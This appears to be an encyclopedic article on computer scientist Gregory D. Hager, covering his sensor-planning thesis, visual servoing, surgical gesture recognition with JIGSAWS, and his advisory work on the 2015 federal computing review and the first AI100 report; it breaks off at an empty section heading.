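# Gregory D. Hager: Career, Research and Public Views on AI

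## Who is Gregory Hager, and how did his university career develop?

Gregory D. Hager (born 1961) is an American computer scientist and the Mandell Bellmore Professor of Computer Science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Most of his work is in computer vision, which uses computers to extract information, such as position or activity, from images and video. He became known for visual servoing, in which a robot uses camera images to guide its movements, and later for the "language of surgery", a programme for describing an operation as a sequence of small gestures that a computer can recognise and grade.

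Hager has also had a say in which computing research the United States pays for. From June 2024 to May 2025, he headed the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research outside medicine. CISE supports computing research of every kind and the large computing facilities that other sciences share. Luther College's *A Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* puts the CISE budget at nearly one billion dollars and its share of non-defence computing research at 80 percent. The 80 percent must refer to publicly funded research, since technology companies spend far more than a billion dollars a year on their own.

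Before that, Hager chaired the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing research departments and laboratories. *Listen to the Catalyzing Computing Podcast, Episode 38* (Douglas, 2022) describes the CCC's goal as getting researchers to debate ambitious long-range problems and agree on which to pursue, then working with funders to turn those plans into programmes. Hager also sat on the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford-based project that reports periodically on AI and society.

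### Luther College and the University of Pennsylvania

Hager first used a computer in 1971, at age ten, on a teletype terminal at his school in Postville, Iowa. Luther College, a small liberal arts college in the same state, had used a state grant to put terminals in the region's schools. He enrolled at Luther in 1979, majored in computer science and mathematics, and wrote code for the college's grading system as a student job. He credits one of his teachers there, Craig Cornelius, with getting him interested in artificial intelligence.

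After graduating in 1983, Hager went to the University of Pennsylvania on an NSF graduate fellowship. He received his master's degree in 1986, according to the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Advanced Study and a Johns Hopkins biography, *Gregory D. Hager*. Some sources give 1985, which is probably a mistake. He completed his doctorate in 1988 under Max Mintz in the university's robotics laboratory.

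Hager's thesis, "Active Reduction of Uncertainty in Multi-Sensor Systems", starts from the problem that a robot has to act on sensor readings that are always somewhat wrong and never cover everything. In the abstract of his thesis proposal, which Finin (1986), in *Seminar*, circulated to an AI discussion group, Hager distinguished random noise in the signal from the limited scope of any sensor. Averaging many readings from the same spot reduces the noise, but the robot has to move its camera to see the far side of a box. Moving takes time, so the robot needs some way to decide which views are worth moving for and when it has seen enough.

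Most robot builders of the period either ignored the uncertainty or patched over it, in the judgement of Hager and Mintz (2013), in *Estimation Procedures for Robust Sensor Control*. (They wrote the paper at Pennsylvania; 2013 is the year it went online.) Their robots took whatever data arrived and then acted cautiously to allow for errors. Hager and Mintz instead treated looking as a kind of experimental design, in which a scientist with a limited budget picks the experiments likely to be most informative. They described a sensor as a device with adjustable settings:

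$$z = H(u, p) + V(u, p)$$

$p$ is the quantity the robot estimates, such as the position of an object, and $u$ is what it can control, such as where to put the camera. $z$ is the sensor reading, $H$ is the reading a perfect sensor would give, and $V$ is the noise, which can also change with the view.

The task comes in through the request that the rest of the robot's software sends to the sensor. A request contains a tolerance $\varepsilon$, meaning how close the answer has to be, together with a priority for trading time against accuracy and a hard deadline. The sensor system sends back an estimate $\hat{p}$ and the probability that it lies within the tolerance. Hager and Mintz could then score any plan of $n$ views, with $u$ now standing for the whole sequence of camera positions:

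$$r = P(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) + c(n, u)$$

The best plan minimizes the chance of missing the tolerance plus a penalty for taking views. Another view is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a miss by more than it adds to the penalty. If a gripper has a centimetre of slack, for example, the robot gains nothing by locating a cup to a tenth of a millimetre, so under this rule it will not spend time trying. The robot can fix the number of views in advance or decide after each one whether to continue. Stopping as soon as it has enough data is more efficient, but the best stopping rule is harder to work out.

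All of this depends on an accurate measure of how good the sensor system's estimates are, and Hager and Mintz found problems with a standard tool for this, the extended Kalman filter. An early attempt, *Information Maps for Active Sensor Control* (1987), used linear estimation theory to chart how much information each viewpoint should yield. But camera measurements are not linear, because the image of an object does not change in proportion as the object turns. The extended Kalman filter deals with this by replacing the curved relation with a straight line through the current best guess.

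Hager and Mintz tested the filter in a simulation of a stereo camera viewing an object on a plane. When the object's orientation was uncertain by 0.1 radians either way (about 6 degrees), the filter predicted an error of 0.0033, and the observed error was 0.0031. At 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees), it predicted 0.1839, but the observed error was 0.5070, so the filter understated its error by almost two thirds. A robot relying on it would stop looking too early when uncertainty about the object was greatest.

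Hager's alternative was to lay a grid over the possible values of the unknown and update the probability of each with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In *Computational Methods for Task-Directed Sensor Data Fusion and Sensor Planning*, a technical report of July 1990, he generalized the method so that it does not depend on a particular sensor or task. The user specifies what information the task needs, how much different errors matter and what resources each observation uses. Hager tried the method in simulation and on a working system of several sensors.

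Hager's original proposal was more philosophical. He planned to treat sensors as members of a team, each seeing part of the world, and to model the robot's accumulated knowledge with belief systems of the kind philosophers study. His committee included Zoltan Domotor of the philosophy department and the roboticists Ruzena Bajcsy and Richard Paul. In the paper with Mintz and the 1990 report, Hager instead used ordinary probability to model the robot's knowledge.

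Hager's thesis won a dissertation prize in 1988. The TUM Institute for Advanced Study calls it the Morris Ruben Outstanding Dissertation Award, but elsewhere it is called the Rubinoff Dissertation Prize, almost certainly the same award. In 1990 he published a book on the same problem, *Task-Directed Sensor Fusion and Planning*. The publisher's description compares the robot to a walker lost in the woods who climbs to a ridge to find out which way to go, which may be a sensible first move even though it brings the walker no nearer home.

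### Karlsruhe and Yale

Hager went from Pennsylvania to the University of Karlsruhe in Germany on a Fulbright grant. Some accounts date his stay from 1988 to 1990, while others put it at one year. The Fulbright U.S. Scholar Program's grant record, *Gregory Hager*, lists the dates as October 1988 to July 1989 and the project as "Intelligent Sensing and Decision Making for Robotic Systems", a title that suggests it continued his thesis work. He joined the Yale faculty in 1990, according to the TUM Institute for Advanced Study. He may well have stayed in Karlsruhe after the grant ended, which would explain both versions.

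At Yale he began the research on vision-based robotics that established his reputation, including work on visual servoing, in which a robot uses a continuous stream of images to correct its path as it moves. His thesis had dealt with a related problem, in which a robot moves its camera to find out where something is. Both require a program that can turn imperfect images into decisions about movement quickly enough to be useful.

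### Johns Hopkins

In 1999 Hager moved to Johns Hopkins, where he ran the Computational Interaction and Robotics Laboratory and was deputy director of the Engineering Research Center for Computer-Integrated Surgical Systems and Technology. NSF's engineering research centers are large, long-running university groups that develop a whole technology, usually with industrial partners. Hager's center worked on systems that connect medical images, computers and robots to what a surgeon is doing.

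Surgery came to dominate his publications. The TUM Institute for Advanced Study lists nine selected papers by Hager and colleagues from 2006 to 2013, all on operations, surgical training or surgical skill. His appointments changed in the same direction. Besides his post in computer science, he holds joint posts in electrical and computer engineering, mechanical engineering and surgery. Hager, who has spent his career on robots that assist a human operator, told Luther College that the aim is to combine people and computers so that together they can do what neither could do alone.

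Hager says in the Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute's *Gregory Hager, PHD* that he chaired the computer science department from 2010 to 2015. In 2016 he became founding director of the Johns Hopkins Malone Center for Engineering in Healthcare, part of the university's Whiting School of Engineering.

The Malone Center's mission is to speed up research that makes health care more effective and efficient, according to *Malone Fellow (Postdoctoral Researcher) 2026*, a Johns Hopkins University job notice. Healthcare IT News' *Johns Hopkins applies physics and engineering to precision medicine* adds the goal of consistency, meaning that patients should get equally good care whoever treats them. This mission is broader than surgical robotics, since it covers how a hospital is run as well as the instruments in its operating rooms.

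The centre brings engineers and clinicians together largely through people who already work on both sides. Martin Copenhaver, for example, is an operations researcher, who uses mathematics to improve how organisations run. He works in the office that manages capacity at Johns Hopkins Hospital, teaches emergency medicine at the medical school and is affiliated with the Malone Center. He studies how patients move through a hospital, which an engineer could hardly do without access to the wards. The centre also takes on postdoctoral researchers, called Malone Fellows. Its members meet colleagues from across the university at an annual research symposium. The theme in December 2025 was combining human clinicians and AI (JHU Malone Center for Engineering in Healthcare, 2025).

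According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, its partnership with Johns Hopkins Medicine on precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, included plans to work with the Malone Center.

The centre's name comes from John C. Malone, the chairman of the media company Liberty Media and a Johns Hopkins graduate. In January 2011, Baltimore Brew's *Media mogul Malone gives Hopkins $30 million for engineering building* reported that he had given the engineering school $30 million, its largest gift up to then. The money was for Malone Hall, a 56,000-square-foot research building, according to School Construction News' *John Hopkins Alum Donates $30M for Engineering School*. Malone made the gift five years before the centre existed and for a different purpose, so it does not show who paid for the centre.

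Hager went on leave from Johns Hopkins in September 2022 to work for Amazon. The centre's director is now Alexis Battle, a professor of biomedical engineering and computer science who applies machine learning to the human genome, according to *Dr. Alexis Battle*, a profile on ScholarLink, a site that collects information about academics.

### Fellowships and awards

Five professional and scientific societies have elected Hager a fellow, a rank reserved for members with a distinguished record. The reasons below come from NSF's announcement of his appointment to CISE, except the reason for the 2017 election, which follows the wording of the Computing Community Consortium (2017).

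| Year | Society | Reason for election |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional society for electrical engineers, with a large robotics branch | Vision-based robotics |
| 2015 | Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Interventions (MICCAI) Society, for researchers in medical imaging and computer-guided procedures | Imaging and the analysis of surgical technical skill |
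| 2017 | American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE), whose fellows rank among the top two percent of the country's engineers in those fields | Computer-enhanced imaging and image guidance, and measuring from data how well people perform with interventional systems |
| 2018 | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest scientific and educational society in computing | Vision-based robotics |
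| 2019 | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society and the publisher of *Science* | Vision-based robotics and computer-enhanced interventional medicine |

"Interventional" medicine here means procedures in which a doctor works inside the body with instruments, often guided by images. The two medical societies honoured Hager for his later work on surgery. The ACM elected him twelve years after the IEEE did, but still for the robotics work he had begun at Yale.

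In 2014 Hager also received a Hans Fischer Fellowship from the TUM Institute for Advanced Study, which brings outside researchers to Munich to work with groups at the university. He took up an appointment in computer science there as well. One result of his work there was a 2016 paper on recognising actions in video, written with four co-authors, including Nassir Navab, a Munich specialist in medical imaging. Hager won the Innovation Award of the German robot manufacturer KUKA in 2016, and the university made him a TUM Ambassador in 2017.

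## What did his research contribute to computer vision and surgical robotics?

Hager built his reputation at Yale with his work on visual servoing, which uses camera images to guide a robot as it moves. A factory arm usually repeats movements that an engineer programmed in advance, so it misses when a part is a centimetre out of place. A visual servoing system compares the current camera image with the image expected at the goal, moves the robot to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times a second.

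### Visual servoing

Researchers had worked on visual servoing since the late 1970s, according to IEEE's *Visual servoing*. In 1994 Hager organised the first workshop on the subject with Seth Hutchinson of the University of Illinois and the Australian roboticist Peter Corke. Hager and Hutchinson then edited a group of papers for a robotics journal, including the three organisers' introduction to the field, *A tutorial on visual servo control* (Hutchinson, Hager and Corke, 1996).

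In the tutorial, Hager and his co-authors sorted existing systems into types and described them in one mathematical language. IEEE credits them with establishing the field's terminology. The method predates the tutorial, and in a later talk, *Visual Servo ...through the Pages of the Transactions on Robotics*, Hutchinson credits earlier researchers with the method's central matrix. In *Visual Servo Control*, a page about his own research, he writes that some of the tutorial's notation is dated but that the derivations and basic classification are still relevant.

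That classification separates position-based from image-based control. A position-based system calculates where the camera is in three-dimensional space relative to the object, then plans a movement through that space. It needs a calibrated camera and a geometric model of the object, and errors in either carry over into the computed position. An image-based system works directly with the image. If four corners of a box should appear at particular places in the image, the system moves the camera until they do.

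Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, set out the mathematics in modern notation. The error is the difference between where the features appear now, $s$, and where they should appear, $s^*$:

$$e = s - s^*$$

A matrix $L$ links the camera's velocity $v$ (three numbers for movement and three for rotation) to the rate at which the error changes:

$$\dot{e} = Lv$$

For a single point, the entry in $L$ for sideways movement is $-1/Z$, where $Z$ is the point's distance from the camera. The entry is negative because a point drifts left in the image when the camera moves right, and it is divided by $Z$ because distant points drift less.

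The designer wants the error to die away smoothly, at a rate $\lambda$ proportional to its current size. Solving for the velocity that achieves this gives the control law:

$$v = -\lambda L^{+}e$$

$L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$, which does the job of an inverse when the matrix is not square.

Suppose a point is 1 metre away and its image is off to the side by 0.1, measured as a fraction of the distance to the point. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 per second, the camera moves sideways at 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres per second. It slows as the error shrinks, and the error halves about every 1.4 seconds.

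With feedback, a wrong distance estimate changes how fast the robot arrives but not where it stops. Suppose the point is 2 metres away but the controller still uses 1 metre. The camera starts at the same 0.05 metres per second, which moves the more distant point only half as fast across the image. The error therefore takes about 2.8 seconds to halve, but it still goes to zero. A robot that took one picture, calculated a movement and carried it out without checking again would travel 0.1 metres instead of the necessary 0.2 and stop with half the error left.

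This tolerance has a limit because a real camera delivers images at intervals. With ten images a second, each correction in the example removes 5 percent of the error if the assumed distance is right. If the point is much closer than assumed, the corrections become too large. Ignoring delays in the camera and motors, the error would start to grow only if the point were less than 2.5 centimetres away.

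Controlling all six components of the camera's motion is harder. It takes at least three points, and designers normally use more because four different camera positions produce the same image of three points. With extra points, however, the camera can get stuck where the corrections cancel out although the error is not zero. Chaumette and colleagues can guarantee success only when the camera starts near enough to its goal, though they add that the region that counts as near enough is surprisingly large in practice.

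At a workshop in 1996, François Chaumette described a failure in which a camera facing a square target only has to turn 180 degrees about its line of sight, but instead backs away without ever turning. The control law directs each corner of the square along a straight line in the image to the diagonally opposite position. All four lines cross at the centre of the image, so the square has to shrink to a point on the way, and the camera can shrink it only by backing away. Describing each corner by its angle and its distance from the centre fixes the problem, because a pure rotation then changes only the angles.

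### Following a patch of an image

All of this depends on the computer finding the same features in every new image, which is difficult when the object turns, the light changes or a hand passes in front of it. In *Efficient region tracking with parametric models of geometry and illumination*, Hager and Belhumeur (1998) treated these as parts of one problem. Their method follows a whole patch of an image, such as the cover of a book, without needing to find sharp corners.

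The program stores a reference picture of the patch. In each new frame it takes the region where the patch was last seen, undoes the last known shift, rotation and stretching, and subtracts the reference, which leaves a list $r$ of brightness differences, one per pixel. If the patch has moved slightly since the last frame, these differences have a recognisable pattern. If a pale letter on a dark book cover shifts slightly to the right, for example, the pixels along its right-hand edge brighten and those along its left-hand edge darken. The program keeps one such pattern for each kind of motion as the columns of a matrix $M$, and finds the combination of motions that best accounts for the differences:

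$$\delta\mu = -(M^{T}M)^{-1}M^{T}r$$

$\delta\mu$ is the correction to the patch's position and shape. It typically has six components, which cover shifts in two directions, rotation, scale, aspect ratio and shear.

A cloud passing over the sun would also change the brightness, which the program could register as motion. Hager and Belhumeur used the fact that, when there are no shadows, a picture of a matte surface under any distant lamp is a blend of three pictures taken under different lamps. Adding a few more pictures to the blend accounts for most of the effect of shadows too. The program can therefore discount any difference that a change in lighting would explain and treat the rest as motion.

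The method was fast because it did most of the arithmetic in advance. $M$ changes as the patch turns, and rebuilding it for thousands of pixels in every frame would have been slow on the computers of the time. But for motions like these six, $M$ splits into a large part that depends only on the reference picture, which the program computes once, and a small part that depends on the current position. Estimating the motion of a patch of 80 by 70 pixels then takes about 34,000 multiplications per frame. The lighting pictures do not change either, so allowing for light adds no work per frame.

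The method handles obstructions by giving little weight to pixels that differ greatly from the prediction, on the assumption that something is covering them. The patterns in $M$ are accurate only for small changes, so the method needs small movements between frames and loses an object that jumps across the image.

### The language of surgery

At Johns Hopkins, Hager began studying how surgeons move. Trainees traditionally learn by operating under a senior surgeon who judges their technique by eye, which is slow and subjective. Earlier computer systems measured how long a task took, how far the hands travelled and how many movements they made. From these measurements, an instructor could tell that a trainee was slow, but not which part of the task went badly.

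Hager's group borrowed an idea from speech recognition, where a computer breaks continuous sound into words. Hager told HospiMedica in *Deciphering the Language of Surgery* that surgery "has a structure that can be taught and acquired". The group called a single gesture, the equivalent of a word, a "surgeme". Examples include pushing a needle through tissue and pulling the thread with the left hand.

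In *Towards automatic skill evaluation*, Lin and colleagues (2006) tried this on the da Vinci, a surgical robot. Its operator sits at a console and moves two handles to control instruments inside the patient. The robot outputs 192 measurements ten times a second, including the positions and speeds of its joints. Two heart surgeons, one with long experience of the robot and one with little, used it to sew four stitches in imitation skin. The experienced surgeon did this 15 times and the other did it 12 times. A senior heart surgeon had divided the task into eight gestures.

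The program used 72 of the 192 measurements. It combined each reading with readings from shortly before and after, because a single instant gives little information about a movement. With the setting that worked best for the expert, this gave 17 readings covering about three seconds, or 1,224 numbers. A statistical technique called linear discriminant analysis then reduced these to between three and five numbers, chosen to group examples of the same gesture together and keep different gestures far apart. The program then picked the most probable gesture for each moment. It needed readings from slightly later in the recording, so it could not run live.

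It labelled more than 90 percent of moments correctly for both surgeons, but Lin and colleagues had made the task easier in two ways. They merged some gestures, so the best result for the expert used five classes. They also discarded about half a second around each change of gesture, where most of the labelling errors for the expert occurred and where even people struggle to tell when one movement ends. The average gesture lasted a little over three seconds, so this may have removed as much as a sixth of the recording.

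Every surgeon in the test data was also in the training data, and with only one surgeon at each level, there was no way to separate skill from personal habit. The program did not grade the surgeons, but its results suggested how grading might work, since the expert's gestures formed tighter and more distinct groups than the less experienced surgeon's.

In 2009, Carol Reiley and Hager extended this work from gestures to skill. They built statistical models of how people at each skill level move and checked which model best fitted a new recording. On 57 recordings from the da Vinci, models of single gestures identified the skill level every time. Models of the whole task did about as well, but the gesture models also showed what a person had done well or badly, which is more useful to a trainee.

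### A shared test

Results like these were hard to compare because each laboratory used its own recordings, so Johns Hopkins and Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci, released a public dataset called JIGSAWS. Eight surgeons each performed suturing, knot-tying and needle-passing about five times on a bench-top model. According to *Multimodal semi-supervised learning for online recognition of multi-granularity surgical workflows*, the dataset contains video from the robot's two cameras, the motion of the instruments and handles, and a label assigning each frame one of 15 gestures.

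It also has two measures of skill, which *An Automated Skill Assessment Framework Based on Visual Motion Signals* describes. One is the surgeon's self-reported experience with the robot, with under 10 hours for a novice and over 100 for an expert. The other is a score from 6 to 30 that an experienced surgeon gives each performance for qualities such as careful handling of tissue. The two can disagree, since a surgeon with hundreds of hours of experience may still perform badly.

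In 2017 Narges Ahmidi, Hager and colleagues published a benchmark that ran six recognition methods on JIGSAWS under the same rules. Most labelled about 80 percent of the data correctly. In the easier of the benchmark's two kinds of test, the program trains on some of a surgeon's performances and labels another by the same person. In the harder one, the training data includes no performances by the surgeon being tested. On suturing, the accuracy of a hidden Markov model, which treats the gestures as hidden states that follow one another with certain probabilities, fell from about 82 percent in the easier test to about 74 percent in the harder one.

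The harder test is the one that matters for a training tool, because most of its users will be people whose data it was not trained on. The test is also severe for such a small dataset, because only two of the eight surgeons were experts. A program tested on one of them can learn from only one other expert.

Colin Lea, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, worked with Hager and others on a different weakness. Many programs labeled each moment largely on its own, then used a separate model to refine the sequence. In *Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Lea and colleagues (2016) replaced both stages with one neural network. Its first layer detects patterns in short stretches of the recording. Each later layer detects patterns in the previous layer's outputs at a coarser time scale, until the network covers a long stretch of the task. The network then returns to the original time scale and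 labels every frame.

The benefit is clearest in the order of the gestures. If a program labels one long stitch correctly except for a few frames of "pull thread" in the middle, it gets nearly every frame right but reports three gestures instead of one. Researchers measure this with an edit score, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops with each insertion, deletion or substitution needed to correct the sequence. On JIGSAWS suturing videos of surgeons who were not in the training data, a network that processed each frame separately labelled 74 percent of frames correctly but had an edit score of about 38. The temporal convolutional network labelled 81 percent correctly and had an edit score of 83.

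In 2017, Lea, Hager and colleagues added a variant that skips frames at regular intervals to cover longer periods. It trained more than ten times faster than the recurrent networks then in common use, which must process a recording in order. The paper's three datasets showed people preparing food or shopping rather than performing surgery. The method improved on earlier results on these as well, so it contributed to computer vision generally.

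Other researchers soon found that a computer can grade a surgeon's skill without identifying any gestures. A network trained directly on raw motion data assigned the right skill level to 91 to 95 percent of JIGSAWS performances, depending on the task. This weakens the case for using gestures to grade surgeons. Reiley and Hager gave a better reason to identify gestures, which is that trainees need to know what to practise.

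### From the bench to the operating room

A program that works on JIGSAWS may not work in real surgery. Each suturing performance lasts about a minute and a half, according to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention*, and the camera never moves or zooms. Everyone does the same steps in the same setting, so the instruments tend to be in similar places and move in similar directions. In real operations, the camera moves, patients bleed, and anatomy differs between patients.

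Much of the field has the same problem. *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*, a review of 50 studies, found that 21 used JIGSAWS and that 92 percent of the datasets came from a single centre. Because JIGSAWS has only eight participants, dozens of papers may be reporting progress measured largely on the same people. *Machine learning for technical skill assessment in surgery* found that 20 of the 66 studies it reviewed had fewer than ten participants.

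Hager's group had already begun using recordings of real operations. In 2015 Ahmidi, Hager and colleagues studied septoplasty, in which a surgeon straightens the wall between the nostrils. The surgeon works through a narrow opening, using brushing strokes of a flat instrument to lift the lining off the cartilage, and a trainee nearby can see very little. The strokes follow no fixed order, so describing the operation as a sequence of gestures did not suit it. The team instead tracked the instrument and measured how consistent the strokes were and how systematically they covered the surface. From these measurements, a program correctly identified the surgeon's level of training about 72 percent of the time.

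That is well below the near-perfect grades on bench-top tasks, which supports the objection and shows that the original idea needed changing for an operation without a regular sequence. Level of training is also an imperfect measure of skill, because some trainees operate better than others.

Hager and colleagues' 2019 study of cataract surgery came closer to measuring skill itself. It used 99 videos of one step, in which the surgeon tears a round opening in the thin capsule around the lens of the eye. An expert surgeon rated the skill shown in each video on a standard scale, and the researchers trained temporal convolutional networks to tell expert from novice performances. When given the speed of the instrument tips, the network matched the surgeon's rating about 85 percent of the time. This is much better evidence that the approach can work on patients than a bench-top test is. But the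 study covered only one short step, and because a single surgeon rated the videos, the network may have learned that surgeon's preferences along with good technique.

By 2025, researchers were testing whether surgeons' gestures predict patients' outcomes. *End to end AI system for surgical gesture sequence recognition*, from a group led by the urologist Andrew Hung at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, describes a system that recognises gestures in videos of robotic prostate surgery. The system predicted outcomes about as accurately as hand-labelled gestures did (0.79 against 0.75). The field has no common vocabulary of gestures yet, because surgical terms still vary between research groups and labelling video by hand remains slow. Autonomous surgery has advanced separately. In July 2025 Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins, with colleagues at Stanford, reported that a robot called SRT-H had performed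 the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, without human help. It learned from recordings of people doing the task, and one part of the system directs another with short instructions in plain English. This division into small steps resembles Hager's, though he was not an author.

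## What has he done and said about AI's effects on society?

While his laboratory studied surgery, Hager spent much of the 2010s advising on which computing research the government should fund, and his advice was increasingly about AI. Most of his statements on AI and society come from these years. He made many of them jointly, in groups of seven to seventeen people, so he was willing to sign them but would not always have written the same thing himself.

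### The CCC and the 2015 federal review

Hager sat on the council of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) from 2010 to 2017, serving as vice chair in 2013–2014 and chair from 2014 to 2016, according to the CCC. The CCC does much of its work through "visioning" workshops, where researchers discuss what a new area of computing needs. While chair, Hager told Congress that these workshops always include people from industry and government as well as academics, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)* (2017). He also organised several of them, on subjects from robots in manufacturing (2013) to robots in epidemics (2020), and helped write white papers, including one on analysing video from police body cameras.

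In 2015 Hager and Susan Graham, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led a review of federal computing research as a whole. Eighteen agencies coordinate this research, worth about $4 billion, through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which Congress set up in 1991. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) must review the program periodically. For this review it convened seven people from universities and companies, including Eric Schmidt of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The group spoke with more than 60 experts and officials.

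In *Testimony of Dr. Gregory D. Hager* (2015), his written evidence to a House subcommittee that October, Hager backed all the findings and recommendations in PCAST's *Ensuring Leadership in Federally Funded Research and Development in Information Technology* (2015), which covered eight areas of research. He had been a member of the report's working group from outside the council, and the report includes a notice that such members do not necessarily endorse the final text.

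| Area | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | NSF should fund research on building trustworthy systems from end to end and on anticipating attacks |
| Health | Agencies should develop open standards and incentives for using electronic health data, and pay for faster testing of new systems in clinics |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | NSF and the defence research agency DARPA should lead work on reliable autonomy and on how people interact with machines |
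| People and computing | NSF should broaden its research on how people and computers affect each other |
| Privacy | Agencies should expand a joint programme covering the engineering, policy and social sides of privacy |
| High-capability computing | Agencies should jointly fund long-term research on fundamentally new designs, because chips are near their physical limits |
| Big data | NSF should fund work on error estimates, on finding causes in data and on the foundations of neural networks |
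| Foundational research | NSF should keep investing in long-term basic research |

Hager's 2015 testimony to the subcommittee had no separate section on AI. He discussed neural networks under big data and listed AI among examples of foundational research. On privacy, he said technology should not put the burden of protection on the people it is meant to protect. He wanted tools that track the use of personal data automatically, and others that let engineers who aren't privacy experts build systems that protect privacy.

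The review clearly affected how the government classifies its spending. NITRD still sorted its budget largely into categories from 1995, and Hager asked the subcommittee where robotics was supposed to go. His group proposed eight new categories and a review of them every five or six years. NITRD began moving to ten new categories with the 2017 budget.

Hager also warned that universities were losing graduate students and faculty to companies, which he called "eating our seed corn". He added that young academics were tempted to work on short-term problems because more agencies would fund them. Representative Gary Palmer asked whether companies could do the short-term work and leave the rest to the government. Hager replied that few companies still had research groups, so universities were having to do both, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology transcript. That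 answer soon became outdated in AI, where companies now do much of the leading research. His warning about losing people to industry proved more accurate, and he went to Amazon seven years after the hearing.

### The first AI100 report

Horvitz had also started AI100. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the main scientific association for AI, he brought together experts to discuss where the field was heading. Interest in their short report led to the idea of a permanent study, which began at Stanford in 2014. A new panel is to report every five years for at least a century, so that each can see what earlier ones got right and wrong.

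Hager was one of the 17 members of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's first panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. Most were AI researchers, but the panel also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. A standing committee asked them how AI was likely to affect a typical North American city by 2030. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covers eight domains: transport, home and service robots, health care, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. It leaves out military uses because it focuses on city life.

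Hager explained how the panel worked in a post on the CCC's blog, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Each member described an area they knew, looking back to 2000 and forward to 2030. Hager may therefore have supplied the passages on surgical robots, but the panel published the report jointly, without signing individual chapters.

**Health care.** The panel thought AI could improve the health of millions of people, and blamed much of the slow progress on the health system. A few companies controlled the market for electronic records, and their software interrupted doctors with pop-up warnings that they routinely dismissed. Privacy rules kept data in separate institutions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to approve diagnostic software. The panel suggested that regulators could approve new treatments faster if they could rely on good reporting of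 problems afterwards. The first patients would then carry more of the risk.

The panel expected that by 2030 software would sort medical scans by urgency or give a second opinion on them, but would probably not replace radiologists. It valued the da Vinci surgical robot partly because its data could be used to link what surgeons do to how their patients fare. By 2025, researchers were testing that link in prostate surgery.

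**Jobs.** In the near term, the panel expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs, and to create new jobs, which are harder to imagine in advance than the ones it removes. It called it highly unlikely that AI would take all human jobs within a generation. In the long term, it thought most citizens may be unable to earn a socially acceptable living from their work, as owning intellectual capital comes to matter more than labour. The panel considered this a political problem as well as an economic one, and raised the possibility of a guaranteed basic income. It compared AI systems to grown children who support their ageing parents.

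**Regulation.** The panel agreed that it would be misguided to regulate "AI" in general, because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ from one use to another. It preferred to leave drones to the aviation regulator and diagnostic devices to the FDA, with rules suited to each. Its three formal recommendations were:

- Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI.
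- They should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems, including laws that may stop outsiders from examining a company's software.
- Public and private funders should spend more on interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society.

The panel argued against strict rules by citing a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Companies in Spain and France, which had detailed regulations, concentrated on avoiding fines. In Germany and the United States, broader duties, transparency and real enforcement together led companies to hire privacy staff and take more responsibility themselves. The study is useful evidence about how to write a rule, but it covers one kind of harm in five countries, and it supports firm enforcement as much as it counts against strict rules.

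**Danger to humankind.** The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and that nobody was likely to soon. It added that a race of superhuman robots like those in films was not coming soon and was probably not even possible. The panel did expect people to use AI for harmful purposes. It also worried that public fear could slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would impede work on making it safe.

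The panel's positions on danger and regulation both depended on its description of AI in 2016, when no general-purpose system existed and each application took years of specialised work. By late 2026 a single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and companies run such models as agents that pursue a goal for hours with little supervision. Prominent researchers now publicly debate whether AI could escape human control within a few years. It is not yet 2030, but the panel's reasons for confidence are much weaker than they were. The case for regulating each use separately is also weaker, because a fault in one model can now affect many industries at once.

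### What Hager wrote for himself

In his blog post, published the same day as the report, Hager was more interested in how technologies develop than in whether AI was dangerous. He was surprised by how few new and disruptive ideas emerged over the thirty years the panel considered. He found it harder to predict which existing ideas would combine. Researchers had worked on self-driving cars for three decades, and he thought the cars of 2016 were not very different from those of fifteen years earlier. Yet several developments combined to produce a burst of progress that surprised even experts. Cloud computing, deep learning and huge amounts of web data had done the same for computer vision and language.

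Hager suggested that this might happen next in medicine, technology for older people and city transport. In medicine, he pointed to electronic records, machine learning and genomics, which were all maturing at the same time. The largest change of the following decade came instead from language models, in a field he had listed as already transformed. He missed that change, but it supports his more general point that such combinations are hard to predict.

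On more powerful AI, Hager wrote only that later panels might have to wrestle with its social, ethical and philosophical implications. He then quoted the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who held that people should learn to handle dangerous knowledge safely because ignorance solves nothing. Hager plainly favoured continuing the research. In this passage he did not estimate how large the danger might be or explain what safe handling would involve.

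He also called AI100 an uncontrolled experiment, because nobody can know what AI researchers would have chosen to do without the reports. He was still convinced that it would benefit the field and society.

### AI for social good

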